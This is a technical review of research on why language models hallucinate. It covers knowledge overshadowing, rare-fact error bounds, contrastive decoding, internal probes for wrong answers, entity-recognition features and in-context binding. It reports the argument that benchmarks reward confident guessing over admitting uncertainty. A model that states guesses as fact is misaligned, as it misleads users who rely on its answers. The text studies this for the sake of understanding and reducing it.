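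Their results are hard to reconcile with the log-linear law. Zhang and colleagues report that they trained their models until they converged, meaning that the loss had stopped improving noticeably, and still found high rates. One possible reason is that the loss can level off while the model still gets a few rare statements wrong, because those statements contribute little to it. In that case the measured rate, and perhaps its relation to model size, would depend on when training stopped.

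More training may also create new errors. *When Do Hallucinations Arise?* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) treats a model's predictions as a search through a network of linked entities. It finds that memorised links override information in the prompt early in training, and that frequently used chains of links later collapse into direct shortcuts.

### Do larger models do worse?

Both overshadowing papers conclude that larger models overshadow more. They attribute this to larger models compressing information more efficiently, and so absorbing rare facts into common patterns. If the trend held generally, each new generation of models would make this mistake more often.

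The evidence for it is weak. Averaged over the four ratios in the 2024 tests on random strings, R for the Pythia models was 77.3% at 160 million parameters, 78.7% at 410 million, and 78.4% at both 1 and 1.4 billion, then rose to 82.1% at 2.8 billion. Models from other families, with 2.8 to 7 billion parameters, averaged 89% to 91%, but they differ from Pythia in design and training data as well as size. In the table above, the 2.8-billion-parameter Phi-2 has higher rates than the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J at every ratio except 10:1.

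Later studies cover much larger models, but none of them measures R. In *Predictable Confabulations* (2026), Smith, Shock and colleagues asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and automatically checked about 8,900 of the references. Their main analysis covers 16 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. Model size and the number of published works on the topic together explained about 60% of the variation in reference quality, which rose with both. In the fitted formula, a tenfold increase in model size improved quality about as much as a 1,600-fold increase in publications on the topic.

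Llama 3.1 8B got 30% of its references fully correct, and the checker could not match another 42% to any real work. The 405-billion-parameter version got 72% fully correct, with 13% unmatched. The remainder, which includes real papers with wrong authors, years or journals, fell from 28% to 15%. So the references most like recombined claims were also rarer in the larger model, although the remainder includes some that the checker could not classify.

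Scores were still lower on rare topics. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 out of 1 on climate change but 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, a topic with only 32 works in the catalogue. To explain the pattern, Smith and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more room to keep concepts apart, so its stored facts interfere with each other less. This is nearly the opposite of the compression argument. Their study is correlational, and they did not examine the models' internals.

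*KGHaluBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests knowledge of many kinds of entity, reports that models with 8 to 32 billion parameters misunderstood which entity the question was about in 54.75% of cases, compared with 11.91% for larger commercial models. The larger models' rate of detail errors was only about a quarter lower. Their remaining mistakes are therefore mostly wrong details about the right subject, which either overshadowing or a lack of knowledge could cause.

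Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tried to separate errors caused by missing facts from errors made despite knowing them. They described a scientist in terms that fitted two similar people, added one fact that ruled out one of them, and asked which scientist the text described. They also asked two separate questions about the facts needed to decide. Across 2,925 questions, error rates ranged from 2.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 37.2% for DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning. Depending on the model and its settings, 36% to 80% of the errors occurred even though the model had answered both separate questions correctly. When the prompt included both scientists' profiles, errors almost disappeared.

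So large models can have the relevant facts and still fail to use them. The popularity of a name did not explain the failures. In all eight model settings, errors were less frequent when the wrong scientist was the more famous one. Hu and colleagues suggest that the failures depend on how strongly a person is linked to a particular award, institution or field, not on fame in general. They couldn't check this because the training data are secret. Gemini helped to write the questions, so its low error rate may understate how often it fails.

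Extra reasoning before answering cut Claude Sonnet 4.6's errors from 23.9% to 6.2% and DeepSeek's from 37.2% to 10.6%, but it made little difference to GPT-5.2 and did not improve Gemini's results. Together, these studies make it unlikely that overshadowing simply worsens as models grow, but they show that the underlying failure persists in larger models.

### One mechanism for useful and false associations

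To be useful, a model has to apply patterns from its training text to cases it hasn't seen. The overshadowing papers argue that false combinations are a by-product of this ability. Someone who has read a hundred sentences with the same form and ending will expect that ending in the next one, and will usually be right.

Zhang and colleagues supported this argument by measuring how far different training examples push a model's weights in the same direction. Strong agreement usually goes with better performance on new cases, and in their experiments it also went with more overshadowing. Overshadowing also rose when they increased weight decay, a standard technique that keeps weights small to discourage memorising.

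They also offer a mathematical argument that puts an upper limit on a model's error on new common-group cases. One term in the limit is √(log(1/δ) / 2*m*), where *m* is the number of common-group statements and δ is the accepted chance that the limit fails. This term shrinks in proportion to 1/√*m*, not with the logarithm of *m*. With δ at 0.05, it falls from about 0.39 for 10 statements to 0.12 for 100. More common-group statements therefore allow the common pattern to generalise better. But the limit covers only the common group, so it doesn't prove that errors on the rare group must rise.

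Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, tested the idea more directly through *out-of-context reasoning*, in which a model draws a conclusion from facts in its training data rather than in the prompt. They fine-tuned five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on facts about fictitious people. The data included a first fact about everyone, such as living in Paris, but a second fact, such as speaking French, about only a fifth of them. The researchers then tested whether the models would give the second fact for everyone else.

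The models learned to infer one fact about a person from another, often after seeing only four people per pairing. If Raul lives in Paris and the other Parisians in the data speak French, "Raul speaks French" is a sensible inference. But the models also learned arbitrary pairings, such as one between a country and a programming language, and inferred that Raul codes in Java.

The researchers ranked ten possible answers by probability, with 0 as the top rank. For Llama-3-8B, the expected answer's average rank was 0.00 when cities were paired with their real languages, 0.77 when countries were paired with programming languages, and 1.18 when cities were paired with the wrong languages. Guessing among only the five languages used would give an average of 2. On the wrong languages, Mistral averaged 2.10 and Qwen-2 averaged 4.55, so those two had not learned that pairing. Their existing associations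 with Paris probably interfered.

It is also debatable whether "Raul codes in Java" is an error. Everyone in the data who shared Raul's country and had a known programming language coded in Java, and nothing indicated that Raul was different. A careful person might make the same guess, though with less confidence. The experiment shows that models easily turn a coincidence into a rule. In the North Korea case, by contrast, the model fails to account for a word that made a difference in its training data.

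The team's theory explains why a few examples are enough. They analysed a one-layer model and proved that gradient descent, the usual training method, favours weights with a small *nuclear norm*, which roughly means weights that use few independent patterns. Storing one shared pattern for everyone in Paris gives a smaller norm than storing each person separately, and the shared pattern extends to people whose second fact is missing. The associated answer's lead over the alternatives, on a scale where trained facts lead by at least 1, is at least √(*m*train/*m*test) or 1, whichever is smaller. Here *m*train is the number of people with both facts in the training data, and *m*test is the number whose second fact is missing. With one complete person for every four incomplete ones, the lead is at least 0.5. The formula is the same whether the association is real or accidental.

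*Stochastic Chameleons* (2025) found related behaviour in models with up to 70 billion parameters. When a prompt contained irrelevant text, models used abstract classes to choose an answer, and competing internal pathways determined which cue a model followed.

### Facts with no pattern to learn

Overshadowing needs a competing pattern, but some facts have none. Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays, for example. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that errors about such arbitrary facts follow from the statistics of training, even if the training text contains no errors.

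They start from the point that producing a true statement is at least as hard as recognising one. A model that can't tell Mia's real birthday from 364 false ones can't reliably state it. They then estimate how many facts a model will be unable to recognise. If many facts appear only once in the training text, many others probably don't appear at all, just as a birdwatcher who has seen many species only once has probably missed others. They call the share of training examples that are one-time facts the *singleton rate*, *sr*. With at least 99% probability,

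error rate ≥ *sr* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ,

where *E* is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, *N* is the number of training examples, and δ here measures how far the model's probabilities are from being well calibrated. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, *E* is 364 and *N* is 100 million, a perfectly calibrated model will be wrong at least 18% of the time.

This limit applies to *base models*, which haven't yet had the further training that turns them into assistants. A model could avoid it by answering "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that later training doesn't encourage this enough, because most benchmarks give no credit for that answer, while a guess is sometimes right and gets credit.

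The two accounts explain different errors. Overshadowing explains why a model gives a well-known answer to a less common question even though the right answer was in its training data. The rare-fact account explains guesses about facts that appeared in the training data once or never. These guesses may vary between attempts. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates when researchers asked it for Kalai's birthday three times. Overshadowing should produce the same wrong answer more consistently.

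You can't tell from the wording of a false claim which account applies, as in the example of Brenda Johnston and Portland. A guessed birthday is always a real date, but when chatbots guessed the title of Kalai's dissertation, they made up three different ones.

The probabilities a model gives to possible next tokens can help distinguish suppressed knowledge from missing knowledge. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined confident errors by Mistral and Qwen models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. On common facts, the start of the right answer typically ranked fifth or sixth among the possible next tokens. On rare facts, it typically ranked between 16th and 42nd, and in over a third of cases it was not in the top hundred. The errors on common facts look like suppressed knowledge and many of those on rare facts look like missing knowledge, although a low rank alone can't prove that a model never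 stored the fact.

The accounts also overlap. Kalai and colleagues list poor models as a separate source of error and illustrate it with an old type of program that predicts each word from the previous two. Given "She lost it and was completely out of", the program uses only "out of", so it can't determine whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. In overshadowing, the shared words likewise shape the output while the short distinguishing word is lost. A modern model, though, has that word in its input and gives it too little weight.

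### Contrastive decoding

If a model underweights a word in the prompt, one remedy is to increase that word's influence when the model answers. Zhang and colleagues do this with CoDa (Contrastive Decoding to Amplify Overshadowed Knowledge), which requires no further training. *Decoding* is the step that chooses each next word from the model's probabilities. CoDa works as follows:

1. Run the model on the full prompt, *X*, and keep the candidates whose probability is at least 1% of the top candidate's.
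2. Hide one word to make a second prompt, *X*′, and run the model again.
3. Compare the two sets of probabilities to judge whether the model is neglecting the hidden word. If not, hide a different word and repeat.
4. Once a neglected word turns up, score each candidate *y* as log *p*(*y* | *X*) − log *p*(*y* | *X*′), and choose the highest.

Suppose someone asks for a famous African machine learning researcher, and the model gives the Canadian Yoshua Bengio a probability of 0.30 and the Senegalese Moustapha Cissé 0.05. With "African" hidden, the probabilities are 0.40 for Bengio and 0.01 for Cissé. Ordinary decoding picks Bengio because he has the higher probability with the full prompt. CoDa instead divides each candidate's probability with the full prompt by his probability with "African" hidden. It picks Cissé, whose ratio is 0.05/0.01 = 5, over Bengio, whose ratio is 0.30/0.40 = 0.75.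 CoDa uses a separate rule for candidates that pass the 1% cut-off only with the full prompt.

The paper's headline gains on three benchmarks are 27.9, 13.1 and 18.3 percentage points in exactly correct answers. Each is the best of several results for that benchmark.

| Test | Model | Ordinary decoding | CoDa | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overshadow, random strings | Mistral-7B | 21.6% | 49.5% | 27.9 |
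| MemoTrap, proverbs | Llama-2-7B | 28.8% | 41.9% | 13.1 |
| NQ-Swap | Llama-2-7B | 8.5% | 26.8% | 18.3 |

The gains were large, but in all three cases more than half the answers were still wrong. On the other MemoTrap tasks, CoDa added between 5.5 and 9.2 points. It beat the other methods tested, including one that samples several answers and picks the most consistent. That method lowered Llama-2's score on the random strings by 4.4 points, presumably because the samples tended to repeat the same common answer.

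Two of the benchmarks, MemoTrap and NQ-Swap, measure whether a model follows the prompt when it conflicts with what the model memorized, which is slightly different from confusing two stored facts. In MemoTrap, the model must end a familiar proverb with an unfamiliar word. NQ-Swap replaces a name in a document and checks whether the model answers with the new name.

CoDa needs the model's probabilities, which users of a commercial chatbot may not be able to see, and at least one extra run of the model for every word it hides. On general tests with Llama-2-7B, it slightly lowered some scores and slightly raised others. The model's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge exam, fell from 42.7% to 41.2%. CoDa also became less effective as *P* and *L* grew, which is when overshadowing is worst.

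Huang and colleagues tried a different repair in their PhantomCircuit study, removing internal connections that did not help a model distinguish the two groups. This restored the right answer in a fine-tuned 410-million-parameter model, but so far they have done it only for individual prompts. Neither method can recover a fact that the model never stored, such as a stranger's birthday.

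## Is a recombined claim computed differently from an invented one?

Some false answers seem to come from suppressed knowledge, while others are guesses about facts the model never stored. If the two kinds produce different hidden states, researchers could tell them apart even when the wording doesn't help. Cheang and colleagues tested this most directly, by comparing associated errors, unassociated errors and correct answers inside two models.

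### Sorting errors by their dependence on the subject

The researchers turned Wikidata facts about people into 12,293 unfinished sentences, such as "The birth date of [name] is". Two small open models, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B, completed each sentence with their most probable words. A program then extracted names and dates from the completions and checked them against Wikidata. Another language model judged the completions that the program could not match.

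The sentences covered only four relations: father, mother, spouse and date of birth. The researchers left out places because a city, a state and a country can all be correct answers to the same question. The errors about Obama and Chicago and about Johnston and Portland therefore illustrate the idea but don't come from the experiments.

The researchers ran each sentence through the model a second time with attention to the name switched off, to see how much the answer depends on the name. Attention gives each earlier token a weight, which sets how much information flows from it. When the weights on the name are set to zero, later tokens still receive information from "The birth date of" but none from the name.

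They compared the next-token probabilities from the two runs using the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*. If *P* is the original set, *Q* is the set after blocking, and *M* is the average of the two, then

JS(*P*, *Q*) = ½ KL(*P* ‖ *M*) + ½ KL(*Q* ‖ *M*), where KL(*P* ‖ *M*) = Σ *P*(*y*) log₂(*P*(*y*)/*M*(*y*)),

and the sum runs over every possible next token *y*. The result is 0 if blocking changes nothing and 1 if the two sets have no tokens in common. Suppose there are only two possible tokens. If blocking the name cuts the probability of one of them from 90% to 50%, the divergence is about 0.15. If it cuts the probability from 30% to 25%, the divergence is about 0.002.

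With the average divergence for correct answers as the cut-off, the answers fell into these groups.

| Answers | LLaMA-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3,506 | 3,354 |
| Associated errors | 1,406 | 1,284 |
| Unassociated errors | 7,381 | 7,655 |

Both models got fewer than 30% of the answers right, and only about one error in six or seven was associated. These proportions depended heavily on how well known the person was. The researchers divided the subjects into three groups by monthly views of their Wikipedia pages. In the least-viewed group, 5% of LLaMA's answers were correct, 1% were associated errors and 94% were unassociated errors. In the most-viewed group, the figures were 52%, 14% and 34%.

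Associated errors therefore become more common on subjects the model has learned more about. Cheang and colleagues suggest that these could be a substantial share of the errors people see in practice, if people mostly ask about well-known subjects. That seems plausible, but even in the most-viewed group, unassociated errors were more than twice as common as associated ones.

### What associated errors share with correct answers

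In LLaMA, associated errors resembled correct answers at all three stages of recall: building up information about the subject, carrying it to the last token and extracting the answer.

For the first stage, the researchers measured the *norm* (vector length) of the hidden states at the subject's name, which tends to be larger for names that appeared often in training. Associated errors and correct answers had almost the same average norm in every layer. The norm for unassociated errors was about 5% lower in the middle layers, a small but consistent difference.

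The middle layers then passed as much information from the name to the last token for associated errors as for correct answers, and much less for unassociated errors. These results suggest that strong attention to the subject, which other researchers had proposed as a sign of a correct answer, is also a sign of an associated error.

The difference is clearest at the last token. In the early layers, the last-token states for different people had a cosine similarity of about 0.9, where 1 means identical directions. By layer 25 the similarity had fallen to about 0.2 for correct answers and associated errors, but only to about 0.5 for unassociated errors. Information about a particular person makes the states differ. When little of it reaches the last token, the states stay similar because the sentences share most of their wording.

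The final probabilities followed the same pattern. The model concentrated its probability on a few tokens for correct answers and associated errors, but for unassociated errors it spread the probability over many possible answers, such as common first names for somebody's father.

### Probes and refusal training

If associated errors look like correct answers inside the model, a probe should have trouble telling the two apart. The researchers trained probes on three kinds of internal signal and also tested two simpler measures. The table gives the AUROC for separating each kind of error from correct answers in LLaMA.

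| Signal | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention from the last token to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Hidden state of the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

At a cut-off of 0.5, the last-token probe caught 87% of unassociated errors and wrongly flagged about 8% of correct answers. For associated errors, it caught 60% and wrongly flagged 32% of correct answers. Asking the model the same question five times and checking whether the answers agreed also worked less well for associated errors, with an AUROC of 0.62, compared with 0.84 for unassociated ones.

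The researchers also tried to train LLaMA to refuse questions that it would get wrong. In one version, they paired 1,000 questions that had led to unassociated errors with refusals, and left 1,000 correct answers unchanged. The trained model refused 82% of new questions that had led to unassociated errors, but only 28% of those that had led to associated errors. That was about the same rate at which it refused questions it had previously answered correctly (29.5%).

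After training on associated errors instead, the model refused only 33% of new questions of that kind and 23.5% of those that had led to unassociated errors. Cheang and colleagues attribute this to the scattered last-token states, which give the model no common pattern to learn.

They conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling stored knowledge, not whether the answer is true. But the last-token state does distinguish some associated errors from correct answers. The AUROC of 0.69 (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 0.72) is too low to rely on, but clearly better than guessing.

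### How much of the similarity comes from the labels?

The researchers selected associated errors for their dependence on the subject, so it is no surprise that they found a lot of information flowing from the subject in these cases.

Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that they also corrupted the hidden states of the subject and of the last token, neither of which they had used for labelling. Both changes disrupted associated errors about as much as correct answers, and disrupted unassociated errors much less.

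The reply is only partly convincing. The subject's hidden states can affect the last token only through attention, since the MLP processes each token separately. Corrupting those states and blocking attention to them both disrupt the same path, so an answer sensitive to one will usually be sensitive to the other.

The labels probably favour confident errors too. Blocking the subject can cause a large shift when a model puts most of its probability on one name, but there is less to change when it has already spread its probability over hundreds of names, as it would for any unfamiliar person. This may partly explain why the probability of the answer was useless for spotting associated errors.

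The popularity pattern is better evidence, because page views come from outside the model and were not used in the labelling. The refusal results also add information beyond the labels, because the selection did not guarantee that training on one kind of error would fail to carry over to the other.

A stricter test would split the correct answers at the same cut-off. If hidden states reflect recall rather than truth, a probe trained on unassociated errors should mislabel correct answers below the cut-off as errors more often than those above it. The study treats correct answers as a single group, so it doesn't test this prediction.

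The study is also limited to two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, which completed short sentences with a name or a date. The researchers did not test long answers or models that reason before answering.

The study compares two sources of error, not recombined and invented claims. An associated error can also be an invented claim. For example, a model that knows a lot about a politician might name her father by combining a plausible first name with her surname, even though no such man ever existed.

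### Errors about facts the model can recall

Researchers can also study misused knowledge by asking a model for the same fact in several wordings. If the model answers correctly once, it has probably stored the fact, so a wrong answer to another wording needs an explanation other than missing knowledge. This method doesn't rely on attention to label the errors.

In *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024) did this with more than 30,000 prompts, mainly on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. For instance, the model completed "The expertise of Isaac Barrow is in the field of" with "mathematics", but when prompted with "What is Isaac Barrow's professional field? It is", it replied that this was not clear from the biographical information.

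The researchers converted the last token's hidden state into words at every layer to track each candidate answer through the model. When the model answered correctly, the right answer ranked first at one or more layers in about 78% of cases. When the model failed, this happened in 31% of cases. In the other failures, the right answer never ranked first, although the model could rank it first with another wording. In some failures, the right answer rose in the middle layers and later layers lowered its rank again. MLP components contributed more to this drop than attention did.

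Correct answers also tended to gain probability suddenly, around layer 20 of 32. Wrong answers often had some probability from the early layers, before the model had finished processing the question, and they showed no clear jump. A simple classifier that used only the changes in an answer's probability across layers identified wrong answers with 88% accuracy.

This seems to contradict Cheang and colleagues, who found that errors based on stored knowledge look much like correct answers. But Jiang and colleagues counted evasive and irrelevant replies as errors, along with wrong names. In a sample of about 200 errors, only about half gave a wrong name or other entity. If the correct answer is "mathematics", a reply that begins "not clear" is probably much easier to tell apart from it than "physics" would be. The 88% therefore doesn't show that the method can detect when a model substitutes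 one well-known fact for another.

The two studies also have conflicting results about fame. Jiang and colleagues found between 26 and 28 wrong entities in each of four popularity groups. But they had already restricted the sample to facts the model could recall, which removes most of the difference between famous and obscure subjects.

In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) checked more carefully that the models had the relevant knowledge. They asked three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters trivia questions and selected the questions that a model answered correctly every time under direct prompts. They then asked the model these questions in other ordinary prompts and collected its errors. For comparison, they also collected errors on questions that the model consistently failed.

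They tested this division by *steering*, which means adjusting a model's hidden states while it answers, here to push it towards correct answers. Steering shouldn't help if the model doesn't know the correct answer. It removed up to 22% of the errors the model made despite knowing the answer, and less than 8% of the others. The gap supports the division, although most of the errors in both groups remained.

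Models sometimes made these errors with high certainty on questions they could otherwise answer reliably, at a rate Simhi and colleagues put at 9% to 43%. General methods for reducing hallucinations did particularly badly on such cases, and probes trained specifically on them did 1% to 5% better. Different models also failed on different questions, even when they had the same knowledge, so errors collected from one model may not be a good test of another.

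*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* applies a looser test. It counts an error as a *semantic illusion* if any rewording, change of instruction or change in how the model picks its words produces the right answer. If none does and the model doesn't admit uncertainty, the error is a confabulation. With ten rewordings, 62% of wrong answers by Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B were semantic illusions and 36% were confabulations.

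By comparison, only 16% of LLaMA's errors were associated in the study by Cheang and colleagues, though the percentages don't measure the same thing because the questions were different. A single correct answer is also a generous standard, since the models were right on only 13% to 17% of 30 rewordings of a typical semantic illusion, and some of those correct answers may have been lucky guesses.

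The paper does agree with Cheang and colleagues on one point. Detection methods that read internal states found confabulations more often than semantic illusions, so these states seem to reveal that a model lacks knowledge more readily than that it has misused knowledge it has.

### Features for known and unknown names

One reason may be that models represent whether they recognise a name. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for this signal in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They used *sparse autoencoders*, which break a hidden state into a few active *features* from a very large set. Each feature is a direction in the space of hidden states, and researchers can often interpret it by looking at the text that activates it.

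The researchers asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called an entity known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and unknown if it got all of them wrong. Some features in the middle layers were active almost only on known entities, and others almost only on unknown ones. For example, an unknown-entity feature responded to the film "20 Angry Men" but not to "12 Angry Men". The same features distinguished known from unknown entities in all four categories.

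These features also affected the models' behavior. The researchers added α*d* to a hidden state *x*, where *d* is a feature's direction and α sets the strength of the change. When they strengthened the unknown-entity feature, the 2-billion-parameter chat model refused almost every question, including one about a famous basketball player. When they strengthened the known-entity feature, it made up facts about a player who did not exist. The effects were weaker in the larger model.

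The change seems to work by altering recall. The unknown-entity feature reduced later layers' attention to the name, including in the heads that normally extract a person's attributes. Strengthening the known-entity feature increased this attention. These results fit the weak flow of information Cheang and colleagues found for unassociated errors.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a related mechanism in its Claude 3.5 Haiku model. By default, a group of features pushes Claude to reply that it doesn't have enough information. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan activates "known entity" features, which suppress that reply and let Claude answer. The unfamiliar name "Michael Batkin" does not activate them, so Claude declines to answer. When the researchers switched on the "known answer" features, Claude replied that Batkin plays chess.

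The same thing can happen without interference, when Claude recognises a name but lacks the fact it needs. Recognising the name suppresses the refusal, so the model answers anyway. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude 3.5 Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks". The paper is one of the most famous in deep learning, Karpathy's field, but he did not write it. When asked the same question about a less famous researcher, the model replied that it could not name a paper with confidence.

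Some of the known-answer features were weakly active on Karpathy's name. When the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, Claude refused to answer, which is good evidence that recognising the name contributed to the error.

The text of Claude's answer is a recombined claim because it falsely links a real person to a real paper. But the misfire only explains why Claude answered instead of refusing. Once it was no longer refusing, it could have given any title that suited Karpathy's field, whether that of a famous paper or a plausible one that belongs to no work. A recombined claim and an invented one could therefore start with the same failure.

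The features that Ferrando and colleagues studied don't distinguish recombined claims from invented ones either. They respond to the name in the question, not to the model's answer. If a model is asked about Obama and claims that he learned his style from a nonexistent novelist, the features still respond to Obama's name, which the model recognises.

The explanation of Claude's behaviour is also incomplete. The researchers often had to change features by much more than their normal activity before the answer changed. Strengthening the features for unfamiliar names was not enough to make Claude refuse the question about Michael Jordan, although a similar change produced refusals about famous people in the small Gemma model.

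### Signals for individual facts

Recognising a name is only a rough guide to what a model knows, because it may know some facts about a person and not others. In *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*, Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025) found that Gemma 2 2B recalled at least one attribute and failed on at least one other for 1,865 of the 3,669 entities they tested. They therefore looked for a signal about each fact.

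Probes trained on the hidden state just before the answer predicted whether the model would recall a particular attribute, with an AUROC of about 0.90 for both Gemma 2 models. In the Pythia family, the AUROC rose from 0.55 for a model with 70 million parameters to 0.85 for one with 12 billion, so very small models seem to lack the signal.

These scores are much higher than the 0.58 to 0.69 for associated errors, but the labels make the task easier. The researchers counted a fact as known if most of the right answer's tokens were among the model's top 500 candidates, and as forgotten if most were in the bottom 30% of its vocabulary. They left out the cases in between. A model that ranked Chicago first and Honolulu second for Obama's birthplace would answer wrongly, yet the fact would count as known. The probes can detect whether the right answer ranks high among the model's candidates, but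 a high rank doesn't mean the model will give that answer.

Ferrando and colleagues ran a similar test on actual right and wrong answers. In an earlier Gemma chat model with 2 billion parameters, one feature separated the right answers from the wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, this feature responds to passages about things that are undisclosed or under investigation, which suggests that it represents something like "unknown". The researchers did not sort the wrong answers by source, so the feature may mostly detect guesses.

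The strongest case for an internal signal of truth comes from *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a study of 12 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers trained probes on the tokens of the answer after the model had produced it. They then blocked attention to the key words of the question, such as "South Carolina" and "capital", and checked whether the probe's output changed.

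In some cases, the probe's verdict depended on information passing from the question to the answer. In others it didn't, and the verdict stayed almost the same even when the researchers removed the question and gave the model only its own answer. It isn't obvious how an answer alone can reveal that it is false, but the probe may learn that certain answers, such as very common names, are usually wrong.

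Verdicts that depended on the question were more common for popular entities and for questions that the model answered accurately. This matches the popularity pattern for associated errors, but Luo and colleagues drew a more hopeful conclusion and used the difference to build better detectors. One of these adjusts the attention between answer and question according to the type of case. On four sets of questions, it raised the AUROC for Llama-3-8B from 0.70–0.89 to 0.79–0.94.

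The timing of the measurements may explain part of the disagreement. Cheang and colleagues read the hidden states before the answer, when the model had processed only the question. Once "Chicago" is in the text, the model can process it together with "Obama" and "born", and it may recognise a wrong answer more easily than it can avoid giving one.

But a high average score can also hide poor detection of associated errors. A detector that scored 0.93 on unassociated errors and 0.69 on associated ones would score 0.89 on a mixture in LLaMA's proportions, because associated errors make up only 16% of the total. Luo and colleagues don't report a separate score for associated errors, so their detectors could be much better at catching guesses than misplaced facts.

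## Why do models mix up facts that are written in the prompt?

Suppose a user writes "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" and then asks who loves pie. The prompt contains the answer, so the model doesn't need any stored knowledge of Pete or Ann. It only has to keep track of which food goes with which person, which researchers call *binding*. If it answers "Pete", it has made a recombined claim out of two facts in the prompt.

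Mistakes about facts in the prompt are easier to study than mistakes about facts the model learned in training. Outsiders usually can't check what a commercial model learned about Obama, but researchers who write the prompt know every fact in it and can change one at a time.

### Binding IDs

In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) told models, for example, that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, then asked which city each person lives in. They proposed that a model gives each pair an abstract tag, called a *binding ID*, so Alice and France share one tag and Bob and Thailand share another. To answer a question about Bob, the model would look for the country with Bob's tag.

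The tags behave like vectors that the model adds to its hidden states. For the *k*th pair in the prompt,

state of the name = *f*(name) + *b*(*k*), state of the country = *g*(country) + *c*(*k*),

where *f* and *g* represent the words themselves, and *b*(*k*) and *c*(*k*) are the two halves of the tag.

If this is right, swapping the tags on the two countries should make the model place Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. This happened in a LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters, where accuracy fell from at least 99% to at most 3%. Swapping the tags on the names as well brought accuracy back to at least 97%. Adding random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

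Feng and Steinhardt also tested tags they made themselves. When the tags for the two pairs were far apart, the model answered reliably. When they were close together, accuracy fell to about 50%, the same as guessing between two countries. So a model can represent both people and both countries correctly and still match them wrongly, because it can't tell their tags apart. But these prompts had only two or three pairs, and a real document may have dozens.

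### Three ways to find the right pair

Other researchers concluded that models find a pair by its place in the list. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested this idea on longer lists and found three mechanisms working together. Asked who loves pie, a model can find Ann in these ways:

- The *positional mechanism* notes that "pie" is in the second clause and retrieves the name from the second clause.
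- The *lexical mechanism* uses the word "pie" itself and retrieves the name bound to it.
- The *reflexive mechanism* uses a direct pointer to "Ann", which the model worked out at an earlier step.

Models need the reflexive mechanism because a token can't attend to the tokens after it. When a model processes "Ann", it has not yet reached "pie", so the hidden state for "Ann" can't carry "pie" as a label to search for when the question is who loves pie. The opposite question, what Ann loves, is easier because the hidden state for "pie" can include information about Ann.

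In an ordinary prompt, all three mechanisms lead to the same answer, so the researchers wrote pairs of prompts to tell them apart. In one pair, the original prompt reads "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea" and asks what Tim loves. Its partner reads "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea" and asks what Ann loves. They ran the model on the partner, copied the hidden state of its last token, and pasted it into the run on the original prompt just before the model retrieved its answer. The new answer depends on what the copied state contains.

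| What the copied state contains | What the model retrieves from the original prompt | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| The position "second clause" | The food in the second clause | Jam |
| The word "Ann" | The food bound to Ann | Ale |
| A pointer to "pie" | The word "pie" | Pie |
| Nothing used for retrieval | The food bound to Tim | Tea |

"Pie" was also the partner prompt's answer, so the copied state might have contained the finished answer instead of a pointer. To check, the researchers changed the partner prompt so that Ann loved cod, a word that wasn't in the original prompt. Copying the state no longer produced the partner's answer, presumably because the pointer had nothing to point to. When they copied the state one layer later, after the model had retrieved the word, the model answered "cod".

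### How a blurred position leads to a neighbour's attribute

The copying test covered nine Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. All nine did two of the ten binding tasks, and two did all ten. The most detailed results come from the smallest Gemma model, on lists of 20 groups of three items.

Position almost completely determined the answer for groups at the beginning and end of the list, but explained only about 20% of the model's behaviour in the middle. There the model relied more on the other two mechanisms, mostly the reflexive one if the answer came first in its group and mostly the lexical one if it came last. Many of the remaining answers matched none of the three predictions exactly but clustered around the position in the copied state, because the positional signal had become too imprecise to identify a single group.

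Gur-Arieh and colleagues described this with a formula that gives each group *i* a score:

*Y*(*i*) = *w*pos · *N*(*i*; *i*P, *σ*²) + *w*lex · [*i* = *i*L] + *w*ref · [*i* = *i*R].

*i*P, *i*L and *i*R are the groups indicated by the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms, and each *w* is a weight. A statement in square brackets equals 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, so the lexical and reflexive mechanisms each support exactly one group. *N* is a bell curve centred on *i*P, so the positional mechanism also gives some support to nearby groups. The curve's width, *σ*, is greater in the middle of the list.

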